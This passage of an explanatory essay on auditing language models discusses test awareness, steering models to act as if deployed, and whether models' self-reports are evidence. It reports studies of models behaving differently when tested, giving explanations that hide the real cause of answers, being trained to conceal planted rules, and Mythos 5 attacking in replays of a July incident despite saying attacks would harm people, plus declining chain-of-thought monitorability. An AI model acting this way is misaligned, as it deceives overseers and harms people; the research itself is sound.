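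An auditor can make queries harder to recognise as tests by replaying real conversations, though users' privacy limits this. Access to the activations allows a more direct experiment. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025), Tian Hua, Andrew Qin and colleagues trained a model to write code in a certain style only during tests. By adding a pattern to its activations, they could make it behave as if it were not being tested, even when the prompt clearly signalled a test. If a rule still holds after such a change, test awareness probably doesn't explain it. Test awareness is one of the better arguments for white-box access because an auditor limited to queries can't do this experiment.

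### Does a model's own account count as evidence?

Unlike the bank's network, a language model can answer questions about its own rules. But its answer is another query output, and it may come from a different process than the behaviour it describes, so an auditor has to check whether the answer predicts that behaviour.

Language models can sometimes report accurately how they make choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained models to make choices, such as which apartment or loan to take, using randomly chosen weights for each attribute. The models could then report roughly how much weight they gave each attribute. Because the weights were random, the models can't have been repeating common opinions about apartments.

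Models also clearly fail to explain their own answers in some cases. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and rarely mentioned the pattern.

The replays of the July incident are a more recent test with higher stakes. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm real people. It frequently attacked even in situations where it had answered yes. Models from other developers gave similar results. An auditor who had extracted the rule "if an attack would harm real people, then don't attack" from the model's answers would have been wrong in many of these cases.

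A denial is even weaker evidence if training has rewarded it. The AuditBench models followed their planted rules but rarely confessed to them, because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them not to confess. Confessions aren't reliable either, since honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model may use that reasoning to reach its decision. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. It finds that improvements in basic training make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, can also make it better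 at controlling what it writes.

A model's account of itself is therefore best used as a source of hypotheses for the first step of the procedure. The auditor can ask the model for its rule, write down what the rule predicts for 300 new inputs, and then run the model on them in a separate conversation. A useful comparison is a second model's guess at the rule, made without access to the first model. If the first model's account predicts 92% of its replies and the second model's guess predicts 91%, the account adds almost nothing to what an outsider could have guessed.
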